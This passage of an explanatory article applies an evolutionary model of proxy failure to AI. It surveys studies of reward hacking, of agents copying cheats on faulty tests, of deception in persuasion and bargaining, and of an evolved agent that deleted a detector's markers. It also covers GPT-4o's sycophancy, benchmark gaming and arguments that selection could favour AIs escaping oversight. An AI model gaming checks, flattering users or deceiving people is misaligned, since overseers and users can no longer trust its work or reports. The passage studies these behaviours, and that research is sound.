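In the last row every company ends up with misleading measures, even though such companies close twice as fast. Bankruptcy limits the problem only if it removes misled companies faster than gaming creates them. Managers who repair bad measures would improve all three figures, and in practice they probably help more than bankruptcy does. John and colleagues allow for weak selection of this kind, and suggest that persistent proxy failure may be a sign of it.

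The brake also works only if a system has rivals, and Braganza points out that a whole science system or economy may have none. Countries compete for researchers and prestige, but that competition provides little protection if they all compare themselves by publications and citations.

Even strong selection among systems favours whatever helps a system survive, which may not be what people want from it. Competition pushes a social media company to find internal measures that predict profit. If angry users stay online for longer, a measure that favours angry posts can predict profit well. Eliminating failed systems is also a poor safeguard against irreversible harm, because it relies on other systems being able to take over, which is no help if the first failure affects everyone.

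### Applying Braganza's model to AI

Every part of Braganza's model has a rough counterpart in AI:

| In the model | Closest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| Goal | What developers, users or the public want from a system |
| Proxy | Reward during training, a benchmark score, or sales |
| Practice | A learned behaviour, such as checking an answer before giving it |
| Copying | Fine-tuning, distillation and shared prompts |
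| Survival threshold | The standard a model must reach for developers to keep it or customers to buy it |
| Intrinsic incentive | Values that developers train into a model |
| Effort | Computing time spent on a task |

Developers fine-tune a model by training it further for a new purpose, and it keeps many of its old behaviors. In distillation, they train one model on the outputs of another. Prompts are written instructions, which users can pass on without any training.

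Suppose several companies sell AI systems that write software, and customers choose among them by how often the code passes a set of tests. One system often writes code that handles only the cases in the tests. It scores well, so its developer keeps that version and builds the next one from it. A competitor trains its own model on the system's outputs, and users share the prompts that produce the highest scores. The habit spreads even if no one at either company wants it. All three of Darwin's conditions hold, because the systems vary, some habits bring more success than others, and later systems inherit those habits.

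In this example, AI systems are the competitors. AI can also be a tool that people use in existing competitions, and Braganza's model then applies with little change. A researcher who uses AI to write papers still has a career, a limited number of working hours and perhaps a concern for the truth. AI changes how much each practice yields, and the effect depends on which kind of work it makes easier. If AI speeds up writing but not experiments, it most helps researchers who already produce many thin papers. In the simplified version of the model, an advantage of about 5% for pure proxy-seekers was enough to cancel the force that stops the drift. But AI can also make careful work easier, for example by finding statistical errors before publication, just as online recruitment made large samples cheaper for psychologists.

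### Where the comparison breaks down

Most AI training changes a single model step by step rather than selecting among rivals. In gradient training, a program measures how well the model does on some examples, calculates how a small change to each of the model's internal numbers would affect the result, and adjusts them all slightly to improve the result.

Gradient training is closer to the runs in which Braganza's agents chose their own practices, but those agents considered how much they valued the goal as well as their score, while gradient training follows only the score. On Braganza's map, a long enough training run would take a model all the way to the proxy, unless developers added a counterweight, such as a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. The theorems about searching for a high score don't require competitors, so they describe training better than the simulations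 do.

John and colleagues locate competition inside the model by treating an AI system's possible strategies as the agents. In reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, a model tries different answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely at the expense of the others, so the strategies compete. But a strategy does not value anything, so nothing at this level corresponds to the intrinsic incentive. Braganza and colleagues say something similar about most non-human cases, where it often makes no sense to speak of agents that care about the regulator's goal.

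Selection among rivals begins when developers train several versions and keep the best, or when customers choose between products. Even then, the survival threshold in Braganza's model applies only loosely. In that model a fixed share of agents must be losing at any moment, but a developer can keep many AI systems for different purposes, or withdraw a successful one because it is unsafe.

Developers can also change the proxy. If they notice a model exploiting its reward, they can rewrite the reward, train the model again and compare the results on a test that was not used in training. In this respect a developer is more like the owner of a company, who can redesign the incentives, than like anyone in science. But each new reward may also have flaws, and the model will tend to learn to exploit them with further training, so the developer may have to keep revising it.

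A developer can decide how to reward its own models, but it cannot choose the measures by which others judge it, such as the benchmarks customers look at. If it stops optimising for a popular benchmark, it may lose business to companies that carry on, much as Princeton lost standing with students. The comparison with science is therefore stronger for competition among developers than for a single training run.

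A computer can also copy a model without error, whereas students never reproduce their supervisor's methods exactly. In Braganza's simulation, a population that began by working purely for the goal continued to do so only if newcomers copied perfectly. Exact copying could preserve good behaviour across thousands of products, but it could also preserve the same flaw in all of them and leave customers with no better alternative.

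Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google DeepMind, recommend diversity for a related reason in their commentary. They imagine game-playing programs that compete at rock-paper-scissors. If every program plays rock, one that plays paper will take over, followed by one that plays scissors, and the population cycles without improving. In a diverse population, programs have to find better strategies. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues therefore want AI systems to have different objectives and ways of working. Braganza and colleagues agree that using several proxies can slow proxy failure or make it less likely, but warn that combining them into one consistent ranking creates another single proxy.

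The analogy is most doubtful where it matches an AI system's trained values to the intrinsic incentive in Braganza's model. Braganza's agents all care about the goal to the same fixed degree, but training a system to score highly can change the values it learned earlier. Values also restrain his agents partly by making them work harder on worthwhile tasks. A system with a fixed amount of computing may lack this restraint, as do people who cannot work longer hours. Some models can use more computing time on difficult problems, but if developers train them to do so whenever it raises the score, the extra time will not necessarily go to the work that best serves the goal.

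Trained values could still restrain a model directly, for instance by making it refuse to exploit a faulty test, but refusing would lower its score. In the simplified version of Braganza's model, with a goal angle of 45° and fixed effort, an agent that chooses its practice and cares equally about the proxy and the goal scores about 8% less than one that cares only about the proxy. A developer who always kept the highest-scoring version would therefore discard the one that also cared about the goal. Experiments are needed to show whether real training has this effect.

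### Does selection favour selfish AI?

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, took the evolutionary argument much further in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that AI systems will meet the conditions for natural selection because many different systems will exist, developers will copy and adapt the successful ones, and some will spread more than others. He predicted that companies and armed forces will then be under pressure to hand over more decisions to AI, since those that require human approval will be slower than their rivals. In his view, systems with fewer ethical constraints will often have an advantage, and over time the most widespread systems will be those that are good at gaining and keeping influence.

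Hendrycks calls such systems selfish in the biological sense, meaning that they behave in ways that help them spread at the expense of others, here humans. They need not have selfish feelings or intentions. He also argues that the mechanisms that support cooperation in nature might not protect people. Animals often help their relatives, but AI systems would be more closely related to one another than to humans. Animals also help those who can return the favour, but humans may eventually have little to offer AI systems. His proposed remedies include designing AI systems' motives carefully, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

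The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich criticised this argument in *The selfish machine?* They accept that AI systems may satisfy a minimal definition of natural selection, but they think domestication is a better comparison than life in the wild. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and have often preferred obedient ones. Developers and customers can likewise choose AI systems that are docile and useful, so even fierce market competition need not produce selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems very dangerous if they escaped human supervision and reproduced on their own.

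Their objection exposes a gap in Hendrycks's argument. Selection favours whatever trait causes a system to spread, and as long as people decide which systems to copy, that trait may be helpfulness. A system that resists its owner's instructions would be hard to sell. Brennan, Lo and Zhao's mathematical model of an inherited trade-off also supports the objection, since selection in the model eliminated good conduct only if the environment never rewarded it.

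Domestication is less reassuring when breeders cannot see everything they are selecting. Breeders who chose dogs for their flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe. Customers can choose an AI system that appears obedient, but if some systems behave well only when someone is checking, customers will find it hard to tell them from systems that always behave well. Appearing obedient is then a proxy for being obedient, and competition could favour systems that only appear obedient. The disagreement between Hendrycks and his critics therefore depends largely on how well people can observe the traits they want and whether they keep control over which systems get copied.

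## Experiments on AI systems that are optimised, compete or imitate

Researchers can test these arguments more directly on AI systems than on people. They can start many trials from exact copies of one system, record everything it does, and let it optimise a measure for as long as they like. Most experiments so far test only part of the theory. The simplest train a single system on an imperfect score, without rivals or imitation.

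### One system and one score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens to the goal as a language model optimises a proxy. Developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, and then train the language model to score highly with the reward model. Checking how much people really liked each version of the language model would have taken a very large number of human judgements, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those comparisons to serve as proxies. The gold model's score was the goal, and they could compute it at any time.

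They optimised the proxy by reinforcement learning and also by best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-*n* sampling works like a committee that picks the top scorer from *n* candidates. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-*n* sampling it followed

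gold score = d(α − βd),

where *d* measures how far optimisation has moved the model's answers from its original ones. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The number α is the initial rate of improvement, and β reflects how quickly the improvement wears off. The researchers chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and then confirmed it with values up to 60,000.

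According to the formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If best-of-*n* sampling reached the peak at 100 answers, the program would have to choose among about five million before the whole gain disappeared. In reinforcement learning, the term βd becomes β log d, and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Since *d* grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, training for about 2.7 times as long as it takes to reach the peak would erase the whole gain in the gold score.

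The decline in the true score rules out the simplest explanation of the gap, that the proxy's errors are normally distributed and unrelated to the goal, because with such errors the true score would never fall. The errors must either have heavier tails or get worse for the unusual answers that optimisation finds.

Proxies trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores and a smaller gap. It was more surprising that the larger of two language models did not exploit the proxy more than the smaller one, and that a penalty for departing from the original behaviour, the remedy in Goldilocks' Law, did no better than stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty result may depend on their settings. Their gold model was also easier to imitate than people are, because its judgements were always consistent and it belonged to the same family of models as the proxies, so real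 reward models may go wrong sooner.

Many developers now replace the single overall score with a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. A second AI model, the verifier, checks which criteria an answer meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this proxy can mislead. The verifier may give credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet, and the rubric may leave out something important.

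To study the first problem, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong verifier. Three leading models from different companies then checked the verifier's decisions. At regular intervals, the researchers measured how many of the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit were rejected by all three judges. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak verifier and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier was still improving when training ended.

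The second problem remained even with the strong verifier. Judges who compared answers without the rubric preferred those of the original, untrained model. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. This resembles the theorem about omitted features, because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things and did little to penalise errors or padding.

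The size of the decline varies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a medical run in which an independent score peaked at 31% around step 240 and averaged 28% over the last 200 of the 600 steps, while the proxy climbed to 72%. In a science run, the independent score fell 22 points from its peak. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the damage depends mainly on how accurate the proxy is among the best answers, which makes sense because a selective optimiser soon produces only those. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that developers can reduce the damage by combining several reward models or by marking down uncertain scores.

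### Competing for customers, voters and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models write for an audience that chose between rival messages. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The models had instructions to stick to the facts.

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then simulated 20 people with different biographies, each of whom commented on the messages and chose one. El and Zou trained the first model in two ways. The simpler method trained it to imitate the message that most of the audience had chosen. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They tested each trained model against its original version on new material and used GPT-4o to check for false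 or harmful content.

The table gives the results for text feedback. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the contests.

| Task | Model | Contests won by the trained model | Messages with misrepresentation or disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
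| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False content increased in five of the six cases. The clearest example is Qwen on social media, which had the largest gain in popularity and produced almost three times as much disinformation as before. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation, so a gain on the proxy doesn't always come with more false content.

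The pattern is less consistent than El and Zou's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. For elections, the gain and the harms come from different models. Large relative increases can also correspond to very few messages. The 40% rise in misrepresentation for Qwen's sales pitches is about four more pitches out of 1,024. El and Zou ran each check for false content three times, which shows how consistent the checker was, but training the same model again might have given a different result.

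The researchers repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and other demographics instead of biographies. The trained models again became more popular, and misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections again increased. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. The harm therefore depends on what the audience likes.

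A simulated customer can't discover that a phone case is made of the wrong material and return it. El and Zou tested one of their models on people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This closely matches the simulated result, so the gain in persuasiveness also holds for people. But like the simulated customers, these people saw only the descriptions. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know more and punish invented claims.

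The experiment also contains very little competition. During training, the two competing messages came from the same model, and no model could be replaced for losing. El and Zou did not train a comparison model on ratings of single messages, so their results cannot show whether competition made things worse than optimising for approval alone. Economic theory gives no reason to expect a difference, since a contest judged on an imperfect measure distorts effort in the same direction as a piece rate paid on that measure.

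*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) studies bargaining between AI models with separate interests, in which one side has more information than the other. Training a model to maximise its own gain made it more deceptive, even though deception was not part of the reward and a penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. When both sides trained together, they settled into a one-sided pattern of bargaining that left them worse off overall.

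In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), AI agents bid against each other for contracts. Each agent had a private description of its real abilities, but the client, another AI model, saw only what the bidders claimed. After a session, an agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions. Across six models that had not received permission to deceive, the average win rate rose from 6% to 37% after this revision, and the share of conversational turns containing a false claim rose from 48% to 63%.

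The experiment by Ying and colleagues can't show that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, as they conclude, because it contained no population and each agent revised its instructions only once. A population using such a strategy would resist invasion by any rare alternative. Telling agents to favour truthful strategies as they revised did not prevent success either. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract under this guidance, although about 40% of its turns still contained a false claim. However, strategies revised this way transferred less well to new kinds of contract, which could matter if agents reuse what they have learned.

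### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents that work together can also learn from each other's successes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a single session of an AI model. Vaid recorded the design and predictions of each experiment before running it. The experiments used six commercial models, but about 80% of the agents ran on one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

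Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which required a wrong answer, so correct code could not pass them all. The instructions forbade agents to write code tailored to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that made the faulty test pass had cheated.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which explained that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone read this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had not read it. Telling agents how the proxy worked was enough to increase cheating even when they had no one to copy, so this part of the result is about incentives.

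In later rounds, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions. Among those who saw that the system had accepted a cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of copying, because the teams produced the records themselves. If a problem was easy to cheat on, more cheats would have appeared in the record, and more of the agents who read it would have cheated anyway.

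Vaid avoided this difficulty in other experiments by planting the records. A planted record of one accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. The effect is still large, but for Luna, the main model, the rate was already high and roughly doubled.

Further experiments kept the cheat the same and changed only the outcome shown in the record. When the record listed the cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. When an extra line stated that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater, 68% still did. Vaid also replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat (34%) also cheated.

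Vaid offers two explanations. The label may act as permission, which would account for the difference between accepted and rejected cheats. Agents may also learn a working method from the record, even when the cheat was rejected, because they could run the visible tests themselves and see that the code passed. In support of the second explanation, showing an anonymous piece of cheating code to agents working alone raised the number of cheats from 4 to 12 out of 60. Adding that the code came from a teammate whose work the system had accepted made no difference. A team that catches a cheat may therefore need to delete it from the shared record as well as reject it, though Vaid has not tested this.

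Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. If the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, a warning in the team's chat reduced the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. After the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. All the agents were copies of the same model, so the difference can't be explained by naturally dishonest agents being placed next to each other.

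Copying may not explain all of the spread in cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none of the agents with an empty record did. Cheating also rose on only one of the two problems the networks worked on. None of the 3,055 agents working on the other problem cheated, so a practice that spreads quickly on one task may not spread at all on another.

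The habit also passed poorly from one agent to another. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with nothing in the record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Cultural evolution needs practices to outlast the individuals who use them, and the notes preserved very little of this habit. A shared code library or a later model's training data might preserve more.

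One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, resisted completely and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This resembles the role of the intrinsic incentive in Braganza's model, but Vaid didn't vary any model's values, and the models differ in many other ways. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, did much worse in a different setting. Vaid points out that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that the model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

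Hu and colleagues also came closer to combining copying with selection. They used reinforcement learning to produce coding agents that cheated, and these agents passed the strategy on to others, including agents built on stronger models. Systems that assigned work to agents became biased towards those that cheated. Cheating also survived when a system combined several candidate solutions into one answer, a step that might have filtered it out.

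### Selecting agents over generations

Some AI developers now breed agents deliberately. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), each coding agent consists of a fixed language model and a program that determines the agent's tools and workflow. The system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high test scores and few offspring. The parent analyses its test results and rewrites its program to create a child, which joins the archive if it can still edit code.

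After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, up from 20% for the original agent. It also solved 29% of the tasks in a second benchmark that was not used to select it, up from 14%. Selection on the proxy therefore improved performance beyond the first benchmark, as one would expect if the selected changes were mainly better tools for reading and editing files.

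Zhang and colleagues also used the system to fix a fault in the language model, and this time an agent gamed the score. In very long conversations, the model sometimes made up the results of software tests it had never run. To detect this, the researchers added special markers to the record of every real use of a tool, including tests. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a result. Agents scored up to 2 points for avoiding made-up results.

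One agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another got a perfect score after only two rounds of changes by deleting the code that added the markers, so the detector had nothing to find. Its instructions had told it to leave the markers alone. A developer who kept only the highest scorer would have chosen this agent over the one that had made real progress. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that such gaming was more common when they left the code visible.

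In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, new methods arise from random copying errors, but here the parent reads its results and decides what to change. This helps explain how an agent could find such a specific trick within two generations.

Selection had the opposite effect in an experiment at the company Weco AI. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used one agent to rewrite the program of another. The second agent worked on problems such as training a small AI model, and saw a public score as it worked. The researchers' system gave each new version a private score on different data and kept the version only if that score beat the previous best. In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven.

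The researchers then tested the agents on writing fast code for graphics chips, a kind of task that had not influenced the selection. An agent could measure the speed of its code in isolation, but the goal was to speed up a complete program. The original agent gamed the isolated measure in 55% of 38 cases, and the final agent in 32%. An agent that engineers had developed over two years gamed it in 39%.

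Srikanth and colleagues did not select for this honesty directly, and they don't know which changes produced it. A likely reason is that agents that exploited the public score gained nothing on the private one, so selection favoured agents that were wary of misleading scores. The private score would then provide the higher-level selection that John and colleagues describe. However, the evidence is thin. The decline is about nine cases in a single line of agents, although the researchers completed two further runs of the selection process.

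Both breeding experiments were far too short to test for slow drift. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, advantages of less than 1% accumulated over a million steps. An agent that can solve half of all tasks will often score between 43% and 57% on a sample of 60, so a 1% advantage would be undetectable. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) concludes from tests of seven methods that progress in breeding agents often stalls because the scores are too noisy to identify the better ones. Noise hinders gradual deterioration as well as improvement, but it gives little protection against a trick that produces a perfect score.

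A rising average can also hide losses. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 evolved agents with their ancestors and found that every one had become able to do some new tasks and unable to do some old ones. One became 5.2 percentage points more reliable overall but could no longer do ten tasks that its ancestor could. If the lost abilities matter more to users than the new ones, selection has made the agent worse for them, even though the benchmark is accurate.

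In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the proxy changes over time because the evaluators evolve together with the agents they judge. For example, a program that grades mathematical proofs develops its own marking scheme, while grades from human experts keep it from drifting. Another part of the system searches for reviewers that are equally strict with work by humans and by AI, because AI reviewers tend to favour AI work. This is a deliberate version of the proxy treadmill, and it depends on some human judgements that the agents can't influence.

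### Which parts have been combined

The table shows which elements of Braganza's theory the main experiments contain.

| Experiment | Competition | Copying or inheritance | Selection over generations | Concern for the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Two messages from one model | None | None | Same instruction to be truthful throughout |
| Ying and colleagues | Rival bidders | None | None | Instructions varied |
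| Vaid | None | From teammates | None | Differed between models, but not by design |
| Zhang and colleagues | For the chance to reproduce | From parent to child | 80 rounds | Not varied |
| Srikanth and colleagues | To replace the current best agent | From parent to child | 99 rewrites | Not varied |

None of these experiments combines all four elements while deliberately varying how much the agents care about the goal. Researchers could train several versions of a model that differ in how firmly they refuse to exploit a faulty test. They would then use the test scores to choose which versions to copy, and check over many generations whether the refusals disappeared. A second population, copied at random, would show how much of any change was due to selection.

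Vaid's results suggest that selecting agents by their test scores would favour cheats if the tests were faulty and nobody checked how the agents passed. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule every time, so its work could never pass, and a developer who kept only agents with passing code would have discarded it in the first round. Correct, hidden tests would remove the cheats' advantage. But an agent that stops and reports a problem may have no code to submit, so the developer would still have to give credit for the report.

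## Observations of deployed AI systems and their developers

Developers use scores much like those in the experiments to decide which AI systems to release. Outsiders seldom see how they make these decisions, but a few cases have become public, usually because something went wrong.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and described the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

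OpenAI's goal was an assistant that serves its users well. It trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. An update to GPT‑4o added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

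The competition took place inside OpenAI. Possible answers competed for reward during training, and the updated model then had to look better than the existing one. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

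The trial with users was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but training had not optimised the model to please the testers. OpenAI now says it will block a release based on such impressions even if the user trials look good.

OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of the full release and could correct it quickly because it controlled both the reward and the product. The change was also abrupt, and might have been much harder to notice if flattery had increased slightly with each of several updates. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the new signal, so its explanation of the cause is an informed judgement rather than an experimental result.

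### Rankings in Chatbot Arena

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena ask a question, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model. The scores are meant to identify the models that people would find most useful, and developers compete for the highest score. According to *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025), people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

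In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that some developers privately tested many versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard. The team began investigating after noticing that visitors seemed to see Cohere's model less often than others.

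Publishing only the best of several scores exaggerates a model's ability, just as the hiring committee overestimates the winner among many candidates. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point difference was luck. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

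LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the advantage from testing multiple versions. Singh and colleagues had simulated this advantage, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena replied that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. It added that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and were the same for every developer.

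LMArena is right that new votes will remove an advantage due to luck, but they will not remove real differences in how much voters like each version. LMArena counts these differences as improvements and thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the goal is to please voters, but users who tried the flattering GPT-4o also liked it, and in El and Zou's experiments, models trained to win over an audience usually made more false claims too.

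Developers can also train on the questions that Arena visitors ask. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from the Arena. On a set of 500 difficult Arena questions, the win rate against a fixed rival rose from 23.5% with no Arena examples to 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. As with the Chicago pupils, the gains were largely specific to one test. LMArena objected that an AI model had judged the answers to the 500 questions, so the experiment does not show how much a developer would gain in the real rankings.

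Another dispute was mostly about definitions. LMArena said that open models accounted for 40.9% of its data, rather than less than 9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Including models that anyone can download raises the share in Singh and colleagues' own data to 38.6%.

LMArena agreed to label a released model's score provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes, if the developer had tested more than 10 versions at once. Singh and colleagues wanted a stricter rule under which developers could never withdraw a score.

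### Programming tests and their replacements

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real open-source software. A model has to change the code to fix each problem, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI created the benchmark in August 2024 by asking engineers to remove faulty problems from an older one. The score became a standard way for developers to compare their models' software engineering ability. OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons.

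One reason was that many tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One problem required a function with a particular name that its description never mentioned. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that could not solve any of them would score at most 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, an independent evaluator, gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems were faulty, and now labels the benchmark "flawed".

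The other reason was that some of the answers were in the models' training data. OpenAI questioned three leading models from different companies, and each could reproduce details of the original solutions or problem descriptions. This can happen without cheating, because developers train on public code, which includes the solutions.

Faulty tests make models look worse than they are, and familiarity with the answers makes them look better. Near the top of the scale, many of the remaining problems have faulty tests that a model can hardly pass without remembering the answer, so further gains increasingly measure memory.

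Code that passes its tests may still not be good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. METR cautions that the AI agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

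OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but models exploited it too. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, writing for the software company Cursor, reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the published fix in 63% of the problems it solved. Its scores dropped sharply when the researchers hid the projects' later history and restricted internet access. The operators of Terminal-Bench, a third benchmark, announced in their *Leaderboard integrity update* that solutions found online would score zero.

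The company Cognition, which sells a coding agent, tried to measure the maintainers' judgement directly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and listed what a change must do for them to accept it. They also tried to pass the tasks with deliberately bad solutions, to find and close loopholes. Cognition keeps the tasks private. Automated tests and an AI reviewer, rather than the maintainers themselves, apply the criteria to the models' work, so the score is still a proxy for the maintainers' decisions.

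Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter requirements less than five months later. The table shows five of the eight models that Cognition compared on the new version and the previous one.

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
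| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Cognition also competes on its own test. In *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), it had advertised its model SWE-2 with a score of 50.0%. SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth on the new version, so the company does not seem to have designed the test to favour its product.

The wider gaps between models could mean that some developers had tuned their models to the old test, or that only the strongest models can handle harder tasks. Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, which added 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one. If that training had mainly taught SWE-2 the quirks of the old test, its advantage over Kimi K3 should have shrunk on the new version. New tasks of the same difficulty as the old ones would provide a clearer check, because harder tasks could not then explain a fall in scores.

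New tests have kept the rankings informative so far, but each takes a lot of work. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks in the first FrontierCode. Corrections also come late. SWE-bench Verified was in wide use for about 18 months before OpenAI abandoned it, and by then customers and investors had long been relying on the scores. Rapid replacement is not always a sign of drift, because a test also becomes useless when models really master the skills it measures. Still, the sequence resembles the proxy treadmill, with each new test more elaborate than the last. Here it has probably improved the measure, since FrontierCode checks qualities that SWE-bench Verified did not measure.

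### Racing while warning about the race

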